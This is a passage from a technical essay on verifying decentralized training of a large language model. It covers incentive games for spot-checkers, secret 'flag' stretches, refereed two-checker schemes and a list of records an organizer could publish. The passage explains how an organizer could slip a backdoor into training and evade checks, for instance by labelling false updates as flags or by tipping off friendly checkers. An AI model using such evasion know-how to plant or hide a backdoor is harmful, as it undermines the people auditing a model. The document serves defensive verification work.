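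*opML* (2024) models the decision to check as a game. Let *C* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for catching a cheat and *L* the checker's loss if a cheat succeeds. A rational checker never checks if the chance of cheating is below *C*/(*R* + *L*). Replaying one Covenant-72B update would cost about $8. If the reward is $1,000 and an undetected cheat costs the checker nothing, checking loses money on average when fewer than 0.8% of updates are false. An organizer who falsified 300 of 104,600 updates would be well below that, at 0.3%. The reward would then have to be about $2,800 to make checking worthwhile, or about $84,000 if only ten updates were false.

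Raising the reward only moves the threshold, because no reward with a fixed maximum can cover the cost of checking as the share of cheats approaches zero (*It Takes Two*, 2024). *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can make honest training and honest checking a stable outcome, in which neither side gains by changing its behavior.

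To give checkers something to find, the trainer secretly picks some stretches of training as "flags" and commits to the list. An ordinary stretch uses the standard random seed, while a flag uses one of two alternatives, so it is still valid training and doesn't harm the model. Checkers must report whether each stretch is ordinary, flag 1 or flag 2, and they earn a reward for every flag they identify. There are two types of flag because, with only one, a checker could call every failed replay a flag without investigating it.

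If a tenth of the stretches are flags, the reward for each flag must, by Zhao and colleagues' formula, be more than 21 times the cost of replaying a stretch, or $168 for a Covenant-72B update. A checker would earn an average of at least $16.80 per update for about $8.80 of work, even if nobody cheated.

Flags make cheats harder to catch, because a trainer can label a false stretch as a flag. If a checker finds that the stretch isn't ordinary, it tries one of the alternative seeds, and if that fails too, it assumes the stretch is the other flag. This matches the trainer's false label half the time, so the checker catches only half of these cheats. A verifier would need to replay about twice as many updates for the same chance of catching a cheat. *SEDULity* (2025), a later blockchain design, uses the same 50% detection rate. If a checker and a trainer disagree about a flag, several checkers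 vote, so most of them have to be honest for the result to be reliable.

Zhao and colleagues aim only to make cheating unprofitable for someone who wants to avoid the work of training. Their main guarantee doesn't cover an organizer who does all the work and is willing to lose money to plant a backdoor. Flags still help against such an organizer because they keep the checkers working, but someone other than the organizer has to choose them, or the organizer could tell friendly checkers where they are.

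### Two checkers and a referee

Refereed computation reduces how much outsiders need to trust any one checker. In Arun and colleagues' system, a referee settles any mismatch between the parties, so only one of them needs to be honest, whereas a committee vote needs an honest majority. Having two parties replay the 1% sample would cost about $15,000, compared with $37,000 for a committee of five.

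The parties must also be independent in practice. Arun and colleagues warn against using parties that might collude or share a fault, for instance because they rent from the same data center. Arun and colleagues do not resolve how to pay people for doing the work and taking part in disputes. Using a blockchain program as the referee is also difficult because the Ethereum Virtual Machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

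A referee can settle disputes between the two checkers, but no dispute arises if both report success without replaying anything. If training is exactly repeatable, whoever pays the checkers could ask them for the hash of the weights at an unpublished point, say after step 17 of 30. A checker could get that hash only by doing the replay or by colluding with someone who had done it.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how the approach is already used in Judge, a system for verifying model evaluations. A referee in Judge settles what score a model earned, but the score doesn't show how the model was trained.

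In a newer line of theory, a judge with few resources learns about finished models from two rival experts, one of them honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how such a judge can pick the more accurate of two models while looking up only one correct answer itself. The experts evaluate the models on test inputs. If they disagree about a value, the judge checks one disputed value and from then on believes the expert who was right.

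In the most demanding version, the experts supply random inputs on which the two models differ, even if such inputs are extremely rare. This would be valuable for comparing a suspect release with a clean copy, because a backdoor may affect only inputs that contain its trigger. But the experts' work can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and Canetti and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that no general method avoids this. The judge also needs a clean copy, and an outsider who had one could use it instead of the suspect release.

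### The least an organizer could publish

Most of the useful records are small. An organizer who can't afford to store hundreds of terabytes could still publish the following.

1. Before the run, the rule and public random number that generate the starting weights, or the hash of the exact model the run starts from.
2. The full training code, with the version of every library and a dated entry for each later change, including the round in which it took effect.
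3. A hash of every training sequence (about 17 GB), the script that turned the original text into tokens, and the rule for the data order. The organizer should post a single hash covering all of this before training starts.
4. After every round, a signed record with the hash of the shared weights, the hashes of all submitted updates, their scores, the list of those selected, the step size and a note of any restart. At about 1 KB per round, this comes to 6 MB for the run.
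5. From each contributor, a hash of its private training state at the start of each round, its type of GPU, its software versions and its training script. The hashes take up about 5 MB. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured on an Apple M3 chip, hashing one state would take a little over two minutes.
6. For every post-run stage, all the training examples in order, the settings and the seeds. The 14.8 billion tokens of the chat training would take up about 59 GB.
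7. A signed list of hashes for the released files, with instructions for repeating any conversion.

The records in items 4 and 7 should go to a public log that the organizer doesn't run. Everything on the list fits in about 80 GB, which costs little more than a dollar a month to store at the price assumed above. Most of the expense is engineers' time. If the organizer doesn't have the right to publish some of the chat data, an independent auditor could replay the training stage that used the data under a confidentiality agreement.

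The list leaves out the updates themselves, but their hashes are on record, so an outsider can check any copy a contributor has saved, whoever supplies it.
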